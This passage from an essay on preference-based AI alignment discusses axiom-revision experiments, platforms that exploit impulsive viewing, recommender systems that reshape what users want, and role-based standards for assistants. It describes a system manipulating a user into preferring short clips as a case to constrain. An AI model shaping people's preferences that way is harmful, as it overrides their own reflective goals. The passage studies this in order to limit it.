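Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They tested whether people revised their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its reversed version, since some people might revise whenever an experimenter points out a conflict. They found robust evidence of this difference only for transitivity and menu independence. They confirmed the result for menu independence, with smaller effects, in a new online experiment with 451 people.

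They found no such evidence for independence, the axiom Savage had broken, or for the axiom that people should take a lottery that gives a better chance of reaching every prize level. Few people would defend breaking the second axiom, so failing to revise a choice doesn't prove that it expressed a real preference. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations that involve complicated lotteries. This explanation works less well for the axiom that people should choose the same way every time, which is easy to understand. Some people, like the students who hedged between lotteries, may see nothing wrong with varying their choices.

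Revisions are also hard to interpret. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving some "education" or "preaching". A participant who revises her choice may have recognised what she wanted all along, or may have formed a new preference while thinking about the axiom. Even if the preference is new, it could be sensible to follow it if she continues to endorse it, but a single session can't show whether she will.

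### When a platform learns from impulsive use

Online platforms record what people click and how long they stay, treat both as signs of what people want, and seldom ask them to reconsider. In 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argued that this approach can harm users even if the platform aims only to make them happy, because people often act on impulses that conflict with what they want on reflection.

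In a simplified example, a woman opens an app to watch one video, which is worth 5 to her. Each further video is worth −1 to her, because she would rather be doing something else. After every video, she impulsively starts another with probability p, so she watches 1/(1 − p) on average. If p is 0.5, she watches two videos on average and the visit is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the platform finds videos that raise p to 0.9, she watches ten on average and the visit is worth 5 − 9 = −4. She watches five times as many videos, but would have been better off not opening the app.

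If a platform made every video more valuable to a user, she might watch more and be glad of it, so more viewing isn't always a bad sign. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the effect on users depends on which features of the content change. A platform therefore needs evidence beyond viewing time, such as whether users later delete the app or what they say about their visits.

This argument gives more weight to what the woman wants on reflection than to what she does on impulse. That seems right if she repeatedly tries to stop watching and fails. It is harder to justify for someone like Joe, who values spontaneity and merely feels differently at different times.

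### Preferences that the system changes

A system can also change what people want on reflection. Suppose a woman likes long articles, and a system can take any of four actions. The table shows how much better or worse each action would be than doing nothing, judged by her current preferences and by those she would have afterwards.

| What the system does | By her present preferences | By her later preferences |
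|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends better articles | 2 | 2 |
| Shows her short clips until she prefers them | −3 | 8 |
| Persuades her to take piano lessons | −1 | 6 |

The user's present preferences favour recommending better articles, but her later preferences favour showing her clips. Adding the scores under both sets of preferences gives the clips the same total as the piano lessons, although most of us would call the clips manipulation and the lessons education.

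*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a general model of this problem that Micah Carroll and colleagues gave in 2024. In the model, the person's reward function is part of the state, so the system's actions can change it. In their analysis, existing methods favour preferences from different times. IRL uses the early preferences people reveal in demonstrations, RLHF uses judgements people give after an interaction, and many recommendation systems use immediate engagement.

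Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious criterion that allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function in the model. In the example, the system could recommend better articles, but not the clips or the piano lessons. Doing nothing always meets the criterion, and Kanwal and Tran argue that in practice the criterion would often lead the system to do nothing.

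They propose to accept that systems influence preferences and to limit how they do so. In constructive alignment, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it must not create too much conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
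- Bounded influence: it must not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not be expected to increase the factual errors behind her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The woman who came to prefer short clips might be perfectly satisfied at the end, so reflective endorsement alone would not protect her. Bounded influence is meant to prevent such cases. At each time t, we measure the gap

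Δ(t) = distance between her expected preferences with the system and under a baseline,

and require both each gap and the sum of all the gaps to stay within set limits. Suppose her interest in long articles would have stayed at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the system lowers it to 0.75, 0.7 and 0.65 over three weeks. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which add up to 0.30. A limit of 0.25 on the sum would rule this out.

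The result depends on the baseline. If she would otherwise have used a rival app that changed her tastes just as much, the gap would be zero. Kanwal and Tran suggest adapting the baseline to the setting, for example by comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They accept that leaving someone alone is a poor baseline if she is addicted. They describe their constraints as "not uniquely correct" and leave the distance measure and the limits open. A system would also have to infer her changing preferences from her behaviour, but behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish preference from error.

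### Standards for a role, and who chooses them

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences change too much with time and context to serve as the target for a general-purpose assistant, and that people may hold values they can't put on a single scale. They consider reward learning suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. They propose that a general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and that other systems should meet the standards of their own roles. Everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards.

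A pupil who asks a tutoring system to write her essay may prefer a finished essay tonight, but next week wish she had learned to write one. A developer who follows her preferences has to decide which one counts. If the system instead follows the standard that tutors help pupils do their own work, it can refuse to write the essay and help her plan it, without the developer having to choose between her preferences. Developers would also ask annotators whether an answer meets that standard, instead of which answer they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current methods confuse these two kinds of judgement.

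However, judgements about standards may be no more stable than preferences. Rating a request's harmfulness is closer to applying a standard than to stating a preference, but some PluriHarms annotators still gave the same request conflicting scores when it was reworded.

A defender of preferences can add that somebody has to choose the standard, and that satisfying the user's preferences at least leaves that choice to her. If pupils, parents and teachers negotiate the rules for a tutor, each will presumably argue for the rules they prefer, and those preferences may depend on how the options are described. If the developer decides, the rules may reflect only the developer's preferences. The same objection applies to purification, where someone has to decide what counts as an error, and to constructive alignment, where someone has to set the limits.

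This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have stopped relying on preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that standards can be set without anyone's judgement, and they discuss whose judgements should determine them. Negotiated standards have the advantage that people can read and challenge them before a system goes into use. They could also require a system to follow the user's wishes in most matters, so the two approaches need not always conflict.

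But the reply doesn't show that satisfying preferences avoids the problem. The woman has authority over her own life, but a developer who collects only her choices between the bets has already decided not to count the prices she puts on them.
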